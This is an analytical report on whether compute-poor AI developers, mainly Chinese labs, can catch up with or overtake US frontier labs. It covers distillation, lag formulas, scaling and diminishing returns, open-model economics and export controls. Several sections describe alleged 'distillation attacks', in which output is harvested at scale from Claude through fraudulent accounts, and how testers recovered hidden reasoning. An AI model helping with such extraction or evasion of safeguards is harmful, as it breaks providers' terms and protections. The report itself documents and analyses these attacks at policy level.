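Tang's two statements are compatible, because a follower can match today's best models and still fall further behind if the leaders improve faster. On the index that Raschka uses, Tang's prediction came true when Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5, the leading model in June, but by then Anthropic had released better models.

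## How much of the catching up depends on the leaders' own models?

Training on the leaders' models, known as distillation, may let followers close about half of the lead that American companies should get from their extra compute. That estimate rests on very little data. But of the shortcuts open to followers, distillation is the one that most clearly helps them more than it helps leaders.

### Inventing, copying and distilling

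Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers three ways for a compute-poor developer to get more out of its chips. It can invent better methods faster than the leaders do, copy the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models to improve its own. Only invention could take it past the frontier, although catching up might make it easier to overtake the leaders later. Ho judges each approach by whether it helps compute-poor developers more than compute-rich ones.

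Followers probably don't catch up through their own inventions. Ho expects the leaders to innovate faster, if anything, because of their advantages in experiments and pay, and few inventions save enough compute to make up for a tenfold gap. Reasoning models may be an exception, but OpenAI, one of the leaders, developed them first.

Copying can be fast. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, academics who knew only the outline of its design had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and by Ho's rough calculation it took half as much compute to train. Knowing that something is possible also encourages others to try it, and several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

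Still, Ho doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap. One economic study found that a company's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other companies working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. That isn't directly comparable with compute, but it doesn't suggest an enormous effect. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

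The leaders copy too. Ho has heard that Anthropic built its own reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. American companies also use Chinese work. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes how the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor says the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute that went into Composer 2.

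Using the leaders' models helps only developers who are behind, because a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. Ho guesses that this makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

### How distillation works

A developer collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as fixing bugs. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and records the answers, including any visible reasoning. It then throws out the bad answers, for example by running the code or checking a result against a known solution, and trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining text one token at a time.

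The original form of distillation gives the student more information. Suppose the teacher thinks the next word should be "so" with a probability of 70%, "thus" with 20% and "hence" with 10%. In the original method, the student learns all three probabilities by minimising

loss = −Σ p_teacher(token) × ln p_student(token)

summed over all possible tokens. A developer that sees only the finished text knows that the teacher wrote "so". It can minimise only −ln p_student("so"), and it needs many more examples to learn how likely the alternatives were. Nathan Lambert therefore prefers to call the second method training on synthetic data, but most people in the industry call both distillation.

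The teacher's answers save the student compute because the leader has already searched for them. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a hard problem dozens of times before it succeeds. The leader has to run all of those attempts, while the student can start from a successful one. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half of their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. The share of the leaders' compute that distillation might spare a follower has therefore grown a great deal.

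A strong model can also write practice tasks, clean data and grade a student model's work, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A weaker model can grade simple arithmetic, but it takes a strong one to judge whether a student has translated a large program into another programming language without breaking anything. Because the teacher runs on the leader's hardware, the follower can use its own chips for something else.

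The student still needs reinforcement learning of its own, because the teacher's recorded solutions don't show how to recover from mistakes that only the student makes. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, warns that a teacher's outputs don't always improve the student and may not help with reinforcement learning at all. CNAS is more convinced of the benefit, arguing that a student that has first imitated good solutions solves more of the practice problems and so has more successes to learn from. If CNAS is right, distillation makes reinforcement learning cheaper for the follower but doesn't replace it.

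Clark (2025), in *Import AI 400*, describes research on a "capacity gap", in which a small student model eventually stops benefiting as its teacher improves, because it can no longer model what the teacher does. Clark compares this to a five-year-old who can learn from a school mathematics teacher but is confused by a postgraduate tutor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, adds that the result depends partly on the compute available to train the student. A follower whose own models are too small or too weak will therefore get less out of the same recorded answers.

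### What the experiments show

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 as the teacher for several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. It trained them on about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, a tiny amount compared with the trillions used in pre-training. The scores below, from Epoch AI, cover two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME is much the harder) and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science:

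| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the MATH score of its teacher, R1, with a twenty-fifth of the active parameters. But its AIME score was almost two thirds lower than R1's, and its GPQA score was only slightly above the 25% expected from random guessing. Even the largest student, which uses nearly as many parameters per token as R1, scored nine points lower than R1 on GPQA.

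The compute savings are just as uneven. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by at least a hundredfold on MATH. Ho is rightly suspicious of such a large difference. A follower that wants to do well on one kind of problem can save a lot of compute, but competing at the frontier takes a model that does well on most kinds.

Ho found two broader examples. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, trained Olmo 3 on a sixth as many tokens as the best open models of its size, and so with a sixth of the training compute. Olmo 3 beat them on several benchmarks. Distillation was only one of the methods used, so it must have accounted for less than a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from larger ones, probably have several times fewer parameters than the originals. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5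 mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models are often much worse at recalling facts.

OpenAI had advantages here over an outside follower, since it can see its teacher model's probabilities and choose any teacher it likes. Meta went further with some of its Llama 4 models and trained the small model alongside a much larger one that was still in training, which followers can't easily do with somebody else's model.

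### From compute saved to months gained

The Institute for Progress estimates how much all this matters for China. Of the 13-month lead that it expects from the Americans' 16-fold advantage in compute, distillation recovers about 6.5 months, according to ChinaTalk. If distillation multiplies the follower's effective compute by s, the lag formula becomes

remaining lag = ln(R / s) / ln(G)

where R is the compute gap and G is the yearly growth of effective compute at the frontier. Recovering half of the lead is thus equivalent to a fourfold saving. With a 16-fold gap and 13-fold yearly growth, other savings would have the following effects:

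| Saving from distillation | Months recovered | Remaining lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13 months |
| 2× | 3 | 10 months |
| 4× | 6.5 | 6.5 months |
| 6× | 8 | 5 months |
| 10× | 11 | 2 months |

Ho's estimate of "several-fold" is consistent with fourfold, but the two estimates support each other less than independent ones would, because both rely on the experiments with R1 and Qwen. Those experiments trained small student models and tested them on mathematics and science, while followers now train models with trillions of parameters to work as agents. ChinaTalk itself calls the evidence scarce.

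The estimate also implies a lag close to the one researchers measure. This is weak confirmation, because better Chinese methods or a smaller gap in the training runs that matter could also explain a lag of that size.

A direct test would be very difficult. As CNAS explains, it would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the data nor the starting model. At today's scale, the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well at coding and science and worse at abstract puzzles. We would expect this pattern if they had learned from American models, but also if Chinese developers had concentrated on the most useful skills.

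Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft believes that the gap, now three to six months, could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. By the lag formula, that corresponds to a saving of somewhat less than two- to fourfold.

Fast following includes more than distillation. ChinaTalk calls it "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to avoid the wind, and suspects that it is worth more than 6.5 months in total. For example, the leading developers pay high prices for new datasets and for practice environments used in reinforcement learning, which suppliers often sell more widely a few months later. If the price has fallen to a tenth by then, a follower saves most of the money by waiting. Followers also learn which techniques work from publications, gossip and new employees, and some may benefit from stolen secrets. *"How many months are Chinese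 models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) also counts smuggled chips and the use of American models as research assistants among the capabilities that China derives from the United States.

ChinaTalk concludes that without any fast following, Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind. That is almost exactly the lag that compute alone predicts, so the estimate implies that they are no more efficient than the Americans in their own research. DeepSeek's V3 did well for its compute, so the estimate may slightly overstate their lag.

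### What Anthropic says it found

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them, mostly about coding. Anthropic called distillation itself legitimate, and said that it and other developers use it on their own models. It objected that these companies had broken its terms and its restrictions on where it offers its services.

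Lambert put the February total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. Even a third of that is many times the few billion tokens DeepSeek used to distil R1.

The alleged collection then grew quickly. In a letter to two senators in June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks to people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, as eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much higher figures:

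| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 0.4 million |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges. At Lambert's rate per exchange, that would be 2 to 5 trillion tokens, which is substantial even compared with the 33 trillion DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro.

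However, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert accepts that distillation can greatly improve a model in a targeted area, but judges the likely impact of the campaigns in the February report "very mixed". But Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

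Outsiders can't check the counts or the attributions. Anthropic competes with all the companies it accuses, and it wants Congress to outlaw distillation on this scale. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. CNAS adds that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for so many capable companies to use distillation if it didn't work. That is a fair argument that distillation helps, but it doesn't show that the gain is as large as six months.

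### The countermeasures of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning and are better at detecting large-scale data harvesting. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests the amount harvested has fallen by 90 to 99%. OpenAI's own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%.

The protective measures might cost Anthropic about 5 to 7% of its revenue, Hindustan Times reports. The company also expects attackers to adapt. Hiding a model's reasoning protects its mathematical skills better than its coding skills, because customers have to see the code it writes and the actions it takes. Coding is also where Chinese developers appear to have learned the most from American models.

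If distillation is worth 6.5 months and the countermeasures hold, Chinese models should gradually fall further behind. There are some signs of this. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the potential gap at up to nine months, up from three to six in September. In the lag formula, a nine-month gap corresponds to a saving of a little over twofold, about half the earlier saving.

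But Washington tightened its rules on renting chips abroad at around the same time, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips. A wider gap could therefore come from less compute as well as less distillation. Chinese developers also still have the data they collected before the autumn, so their next generation of models will be a better test of how much they depend on distillation.

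### The case for homegrown progress

Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5 but gave the public no proof. According to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the two releases were too few to train such a model.

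Moonshot's answer is convincing about pre-training, which could have taken most of that time, but less so about the final stages. DeepSeek trained R1 from its base model in a matter of days, so Moonshot could have used some of Fable 5's outputs in post-training. It could also have collected data from earlier Claude models, which were involved in most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot. So K3 can't be mainly a copy of Fable 5, but it may still have learned a good deal from Claude.

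Fudan University, in Shanghai, accuses the Americans of double standards. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained well-known early models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models without anybody calling it theft, and Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026) reports that Beijing has also accused American companies of copying Chinese models. These complaints are about fairness and don't show how much Chinese developers gained.

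Fudan's technical argument is more useful. A student model can approach its teacher on particular tasks, but the teacher's answers don't contain the design of its network or the software that makes it run efficiently. DeepSeek had to do its own research to develop its compressed attention and its later sparse attention, which skips much of the text at each step. This argument is correct, so distillation can't explain why DeepSeek's models need so little compute per token. The savings from distillation and from efficient design multiply each other. However, the leaders can also use DeepSeek's published designs, whereas distillation mainly helps the follower.

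China also has the researchers to make progress by itself. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their undergraduate degrees there, and 80,000 Hours notes that more and more of them stay to work. Apart from chips, China lacks good training data. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, based partly on visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, describes distillation as a quick way to fill this gap. China has no developed industry of companies like Surge AI in the United States, which pays engineers and consultants to produce training data. One Chinese team said it had tried local suppliers and found the quality poor.

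Interconnected argues that small independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they are desperate for data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. The September allegations don't fit this explanation well, since Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, accounts for about 80% of the alleged exchanges. Interconnected also predicts that losing access to American models would be only a temporary setback, because a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chipmaking equipment. CNAS takes China's shortage of data suppliers as a sign that Chinese developers depend on American models. Both may be right, since Chinese developers could depend on American models now but learn to do without them after a few years without access.

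### ByteDance's ban

In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reportedly told its AI division not to distil any models except ByteDance's own. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese technology outlet LatePost, he reasoned that distillation essentially reproduces what Claude can already do, so it can keep closing the gap but will hardly ever take a company past the leader.

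This was only partly a change of policy, because ByteDance had already banned distilling closed models in 2023, after earlier using OpenAI's products in this way, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. It also may not have been a matter of principle, since the newsletter cites a report by The Information that the company wanted to avoid angering the White House.

The reasoning is sound for distillation alone. Training on a stronger model's answers saves a follower the most compute when it is far behind, and none once it has caught up. The follower then has to do the same kind of research as the leader, with its own practice environments and large-scale experiments, and it may have built little of what that requires. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek was already worried about this in 2024, when he said China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to originality.

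But Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because it had given up distillation, according to Hindustan Times. ByteDance has other sources of revenue and can afford to offer weaker models for a while. An independent company that gave up distillation would lose roughly a fourfold saving in compute while its domestic competitors kept theirs, and it might not survive long enough to benefit.

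A follower could in principle distill what is already known and spend the compute it saves on original research. According to Interconnected, this can work because people still design the models, and resourceful people can surpass those they learned from. But competition pushes followers to spend the savings elsewhere. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some Chinese laboratories distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast".

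## Under what conditions could a developer with less compute draw level or overtake?

A developer with less compute could draw level if extra compute stopped making models much more useful, if the developer found a very efficient method that its rivals didn't have, or if the gap in compute shrank. None of these has yet put such a developer at the frontier. Developers with less compute have done better by competing on price or openness instead of capability, though this has earned them little money.

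### Diminishing returns to compute

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually wipe out the leaders' advantage. They compare a leader whose spending on training grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both start at $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP, and both benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). Loss follows a scaling law with a floor of 1.7:

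L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. After t years, the difference in loss is

1070 × [(3.92ᵗ × 10²⁰)^(−0.155) − (14ᵗ × 10²⁰)^(−0.155)]

which gives:

| Years | Leader's spending on one model | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

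The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's spending keeps growing. With the flatter scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, it peaks after about ten years. No company could spend $110 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, but the paper finds that the result barely changes if the leader's spending stops growing after five years.

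Moonshot's and MiniMax's budgets grow too. If a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, then under the same scaling law its loss above the floor is always 43% higher than the leader's. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the difference in loss shrinks by about a third each year, but the follower remains 11 months behind. That lag comes to matter less only if a small difference in loss means a small difference in usefulness.

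Gundlach and colleagues give two reasons to think that models trained with less compute can draw level. First, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the gap in scores widens and then closes. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds something similar on the harder MMLU-Pro, where ten times the compute now adds only one or two percentage points. Second, the models become harder to tell apart. To be 95% sure which of two models predicts text better, an ideal observer needs a number of tokens equal to about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, or 13 tokens for a difference of 0.2 and 265 for a difference of 0.01. But 265 tokens is only a paragraph or two, and an AI agent may write many thousands on a single task, so the observer could still tell the models apart.

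Long tasks are the main problem for the argument. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability p and can't correct its mistakes. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 98% accurate per step can complete a 34-step task with a 50% success rate. For the same success rate, it can manage 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of one percentage point, which looks trivial on a short test, can double the length of task a model can complete.

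In one test, models received a list of words, each with a number attached, and had to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for more steps. Models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Training them to reason before answering fixed this problem, but making them larger did not.

The group behind *Meek Models* has since narrowed its claim. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit. On a measure without a limit, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extraordinarily slow. Their example uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A leader and a developer with a constant budget start level in March 2023,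 and the second then follows the leader's path at 55% of its speed. Their formulas give these results:

| Measure | Developer | March 2027 | March 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks | Leader | 89% | 99.8% |
| | Constant budget | 56% | 92% |
| Task length at 50% success | Leader | 11 hours | 1,300 hours |
| | Constant budget | 1.3 hours | 18 hours |

The researchers describe these curves as stylised, not as forecasts. In them, the same two models can converge for a customer who needs an hour's work done and diverge for one who wants to hand over a whole project. A follower whose compute stayed at a tenth of the leader's would do better than the one in the table. If time horizons double every seven months, as these curves assume, an 11-month lag means that the follower's models can always handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's.

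*Meek Models* also covers only models that learn to imitate human text. It leaves open whether the result holds for reinforcement learning, which can teach models skills that the text doesn't contain. Its data on real models are mixed. Cheap models were catching up with the best ones on MMLU-Pro, but among models grouped by size, the gap was constant or growing.

If diminishing returns were helping followers, the gap would narrow on measures that have no maximum score. So far, Mozilla's time-horizon estimates, reported by Tom's Hardware, suggest that it is narrowing, but scaling01's trend lines do not.

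### Tasks with a ceiling

On some tasks a follower can draw level because the leader has nothing left to gain. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, in which any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. In the standard model of such games, each player has a strength, and

chance that A beats B = A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength)

If a human champion has a strength of 1 and two chess programs have strengths of 1,000 and 10,000, the programs beat the champion 99.9% and 99.99% of the time, so a customer who only wants to beat humans has no reason to pay for the stronger one. But when the programs play each other, the stronger one wins 91% of the games.

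Most AI applications are probably still far from the technical ceilings that Pilz and colleagues describe, where the training data contain nothing more that helps with the task. But an application can reach a practical ceiling earlier. For instance, a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases gains little from a better language model.

A ceiling doesn't help a follower in a winner-takes-all contest, such as a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. Interconnects argues that as followers reach the ceiling on one task, the best closed models make other, more valuable tasks possible, which keeps open models "in a state of perpetual catch-up".

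We would know that ceilings were spreading if customers stopped moving to better models when they came out. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rapidly growing revenue suggests that many customers still find better models worth paying for.

### A method that the leaders miss or can't keep secret

To overtake the leader, a developer with a tenth of the compute needs a method that makes it more than ten times as efficient as the leader. A 20-fold efficiency gain would put it about three months ahead, until the leader copied the method.

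Reasoning models show how much a new method can add. In the tests by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek's V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, completed more than 100 steps.

They also show how quickly a method can spread. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and hid most of its reasoning from users. DeepSeek had released its own preview by November, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, and it released R1 in January 2025. Pandaily's *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China's o1-Class Reasoning Models Are Being Introduced* reports that several Chinese companies had models in o1's class by then. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored slightly higher than the December version of o1 on two sets of math problems and a software engineering test.

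But OpenAI had kept improving its own models, so the spread of the method brought followers close to the frontier without taking them past it. OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 came out, and it released o3-mini 11 days after. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, R1 scores 139.3, o3-mini 141.0 and o3 146.8.

R1 did draw about level with a model from one compute-rich developer, xAI. Grok 3, released a month later and trained with almost 90 times as much compute, scored 138.7, and the two models' margins of error overlap. R1 had the advantage of step-by-step reasoning, which the tested version of Grok 3 apparently lacked. A new method can therefore make up for a very large compute gap, at least until the developer with more compute adopts it.

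No compute-poor developer seems to have had the most capable model since GPT-4. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, where the leading developers have far more compute than DeepSeek or Moonshot. The nearest case came in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, later had the top score on a test of command-line work. But each test measured a single skill, and neither model has led a broad index.

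In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Nathan Lambert gives open models a small chance of winning outright, which would require either a breakthrough that stayed hidden from the leading companies or a halt in progress at the frontier. Hiding a breakthrough is especially hard for developers that publish their models and methods. Lambert adds that frontier progress now comes from combining many small and medium improvements. If so, there will less often be a single method for the leaders to miss or for a follower to copy.

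A follower that wanted to keep a breakthrough to itself would have to stop publishing. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba was showing signs of moving towards closed releases in April 2026, though it may have had ordinary commercial reasons. There would be clearer evidence of a withheld breakthrough if a developer with little compute led a broad index for longer than the few months a rival needs to train a new model.

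### A slowdown in the leaders' spending

If a leader's stock of compute stopped growing while a follower's tripled each year, a tenfold gap would close in about two years. Some slowdown is likely eventually, because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and can't keep growing at recent rates for long. Fogelson and colleagues similarly argue that the compute gap can keep widening only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the spending.

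A mild slowdown in compute growth would not be enough for the follower to catch up. The same paper proves that if compute grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, and the leader's compute still grew faster, the gap would persist on the same measures. The leader's growth would have to fall to the follower's rate or below.

The companies with the least money might also have to cut back first. Epoch AI found that the five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of them have other profitable businesses. According to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies mainly developing AI models whose annualised revenue wasn't below $1 billion in late 2025. Writing for Interconnects in mid-2026, Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to be the first to have trouble raising money, possibly before the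 end of the year, with the effect on their models appearing three to nine months later.

Chip deliveries don't yet show a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, more than all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But companies order chips long in advance, so investors' doubts in the autumn would take time to affect shipments. If the leading companies cancelled orders while followers kept buying, that would be an early sign of a narrowing gap.

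### More compute for the follower

A follower doesn't need as much compute as the leader to overtake it. In April 2026 OpenAI told investors that its infrastructure gave it a structural lead over Anthropic (Quartz, 2026), but Anthropic had the top-ranked model by the end of the year. However, Anthropic already had more than half of OpenAI's compute.

It is hard for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute to reach half of it. If the leader's compute triples every year, the follower's has to grow more than fivefold a year to get there in three years.

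ChinaTalk estimates that a single developer with half of China's chips would have more compute than Anthropic had at the end of 2025. But giving one developer that many chips would take them from the domestic competitors whose published methods it relies on.

The other possibility is a large supply of Chinese chips. In the essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that the compute gap between American and Chinese developers has not changed much so far, which would explain why the Chinese developers' lag has been fairly steady. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because chip production is hard to expand quickly. After that the outcome is less certain, and China's latest Five-Year Plan suggests that the government wants to invest more in advanced AI. Chinese developers also get compute by smuggling chips and renting them abroad,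 but both depend on how well other countries enforce their rules.

DeepSeek has been allotted far fewer Huawei chips than it needs, so Huawei's deliveries are the figure to watch. A leading Chinese model trained entirely on domestic chips would show that the shortage was easing.

### Price, specialised models and open weights

Followers already win many customers on price, but they collect little of the money. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, describes a study of OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models, from May to September 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and took 96% of the revenue. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, according to Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*

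Use of open models has since grown sharply. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026) puts them at 69% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models in mid-2026. If average prices had stayed the same, that share would bring in about 22% of the revenue, so combining it with the 96% from 2025 would understate what open models earn. The true figure could be higher than 22%, since some newer open models, such as Kimi K3, cost much more than $0.23. Mozilla still put open models' share of revenue at 4% in July 2026, but that number appears to come from the 2025 data.

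Low prices alone don't persuade every customer to switch models. Nagle found that developers often stayed with a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better, because they had built their software around the closed model, trusted a well-known supplier or wanted contractual guarantees. The study estimates that switching could save customers about $25 billion a year, but the estimate leaves out the cost of switching and relies on public rankings, which may overstate how good open models are.

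SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers in May 2026 and found that more had adopted open models than closed ones (79% against 71%), but fewer had put open models into finished products (51% against 63%). Large companies were much more likely than small ones to use closed models in production (73% against 54%). Company size made almost no difference for open models, so a shortage of money or expertise probably isn't what keeps open models out of production.

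Specialised models may be a better opportunity. Lambert argues in Interconnects that small open models could do repetitive tasks ten times as fast as the best closed models and at a hundredth of the cost. Small developers have succeeded with specialised models before. In 2023, according to Pilz and colleagues, several models that were much weaker than GPT-4 overall beat it in finance, coding assistance or role-playing. A specialised model is safest on a task with a limit to how well it can be done, because once it reaches that limit, a general model can't outperform it. It can still lose on price, since the leading companies also sell small, cheap models.

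Open weights attract customers who want to keep their data on their own servers or avoid depending on one supplier, but few of these customers can run the largest models. The files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Any cloud company with enough chips can also offer the model, and competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, expects open models to create more total value than the frontier companies do, but expects many different firms to share it. The developer that trained the model may earn too little from it to pay for a larger one.

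The table sets out where each condition stands and which kind of winning it could deliver.

| Condition | Status in December 2026 | Kind of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to compute | Clear on short tests with a maximum score, disputed on long tasks | Near-parity at the frontier, but only if it extends to long tasks |
| A ceiling on the task | Reached in chess and some narrow applications | The cheapest model for that task |
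| A new method | Followers copy within months, but none has led a broad index | The frontier for a few months, or a lasting lead if rivals can't copy it |
| Slower spending by the leaders | Investors are nervous, but chip shipments are still growing | Parity at the frontier, if followers keep their own funding |
| More compute for the follower | Growing, with no clear narrowing of the gap | The frontier, and possibly a lasting lead |
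| Price, specialised models and open weights | Already winning a large share of use on OpenRouter | Low prices and many users, with a smaller share of revenue |

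## What does the contest imply for export controls and rules based on compute?

The more compute decides who leads in AI, the easier it is for governments to control the technology. Only a handful of companies make advanced chips, and few developers can buy hundreds of thousands of them, so a government can restrict the supply or supervise everyone who trains a model above a certain size. If efficiency decides who leads, such rules are easier to evade and become less effective over time, because better methods can spread abroad in published papers and let people do the same work with fewer chips.

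On the evidence so far, compute strongly influences who can advance the frontier, while efficiency and fast following determine how soon others reach a level the frontier has already passed. Rules based on compute should therefore be better at stopping a rival from taking the lead than at stopping it from gaining a particular capability.

### What export controls can and can't do

The United States began restricting China's access to the most advanced chipmaking equipment in 2018 and to AI chips in 2022. Lennart Heim supports these controls in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, but argues that they affect a country's whole AI industry much more than any single training run. Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 chips, less than 1% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China has. No plausible control would have left China with fewer than 20,000 chips. But with less compute in total,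 Chinese companies can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, which is why Moonshot had a waiting list for K3.

Heim expected the controls to matter more as training runs grew. China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and the larger cluster would use more power and be harder to run. The controls also raise costs. A developer that pays two and a half times as much per unit of compute, as Huawei did at Horinger, gets 40% of the compute for the same money. If effective compute at the frontier grows 13-fold a year, this shortfall puts the developer about four months behind.

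But the controls don't explain the whole gap. In 2025, MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about an eleventh of what Anthropic spent on compute, so they couldn't have matched it even if they had been free to buy any chip.

Enforcement has also been poor. In 2024 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC broke the rules by making about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company. Heim estimates that their combined computing power equals that of about a million H100s, more than a third of what China is thought to have had at the end of 2025. By comparison, smugglers typically moved tens of thousands of chips. The 2022 rules also had errors in their technical limits, which let Nvidia modify its chips slightly and sell them to China as the A800 and H800.

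### Do the controls push rivals to innovate?

DeepSeek worked around the slow connections between its H800 chips, which shows that restrictions can encourage innovation. But its methods mostly made up for that limitation, and American developers could copy them.

Chinese companies are also developing their own chips. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming platform to Huawei's. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

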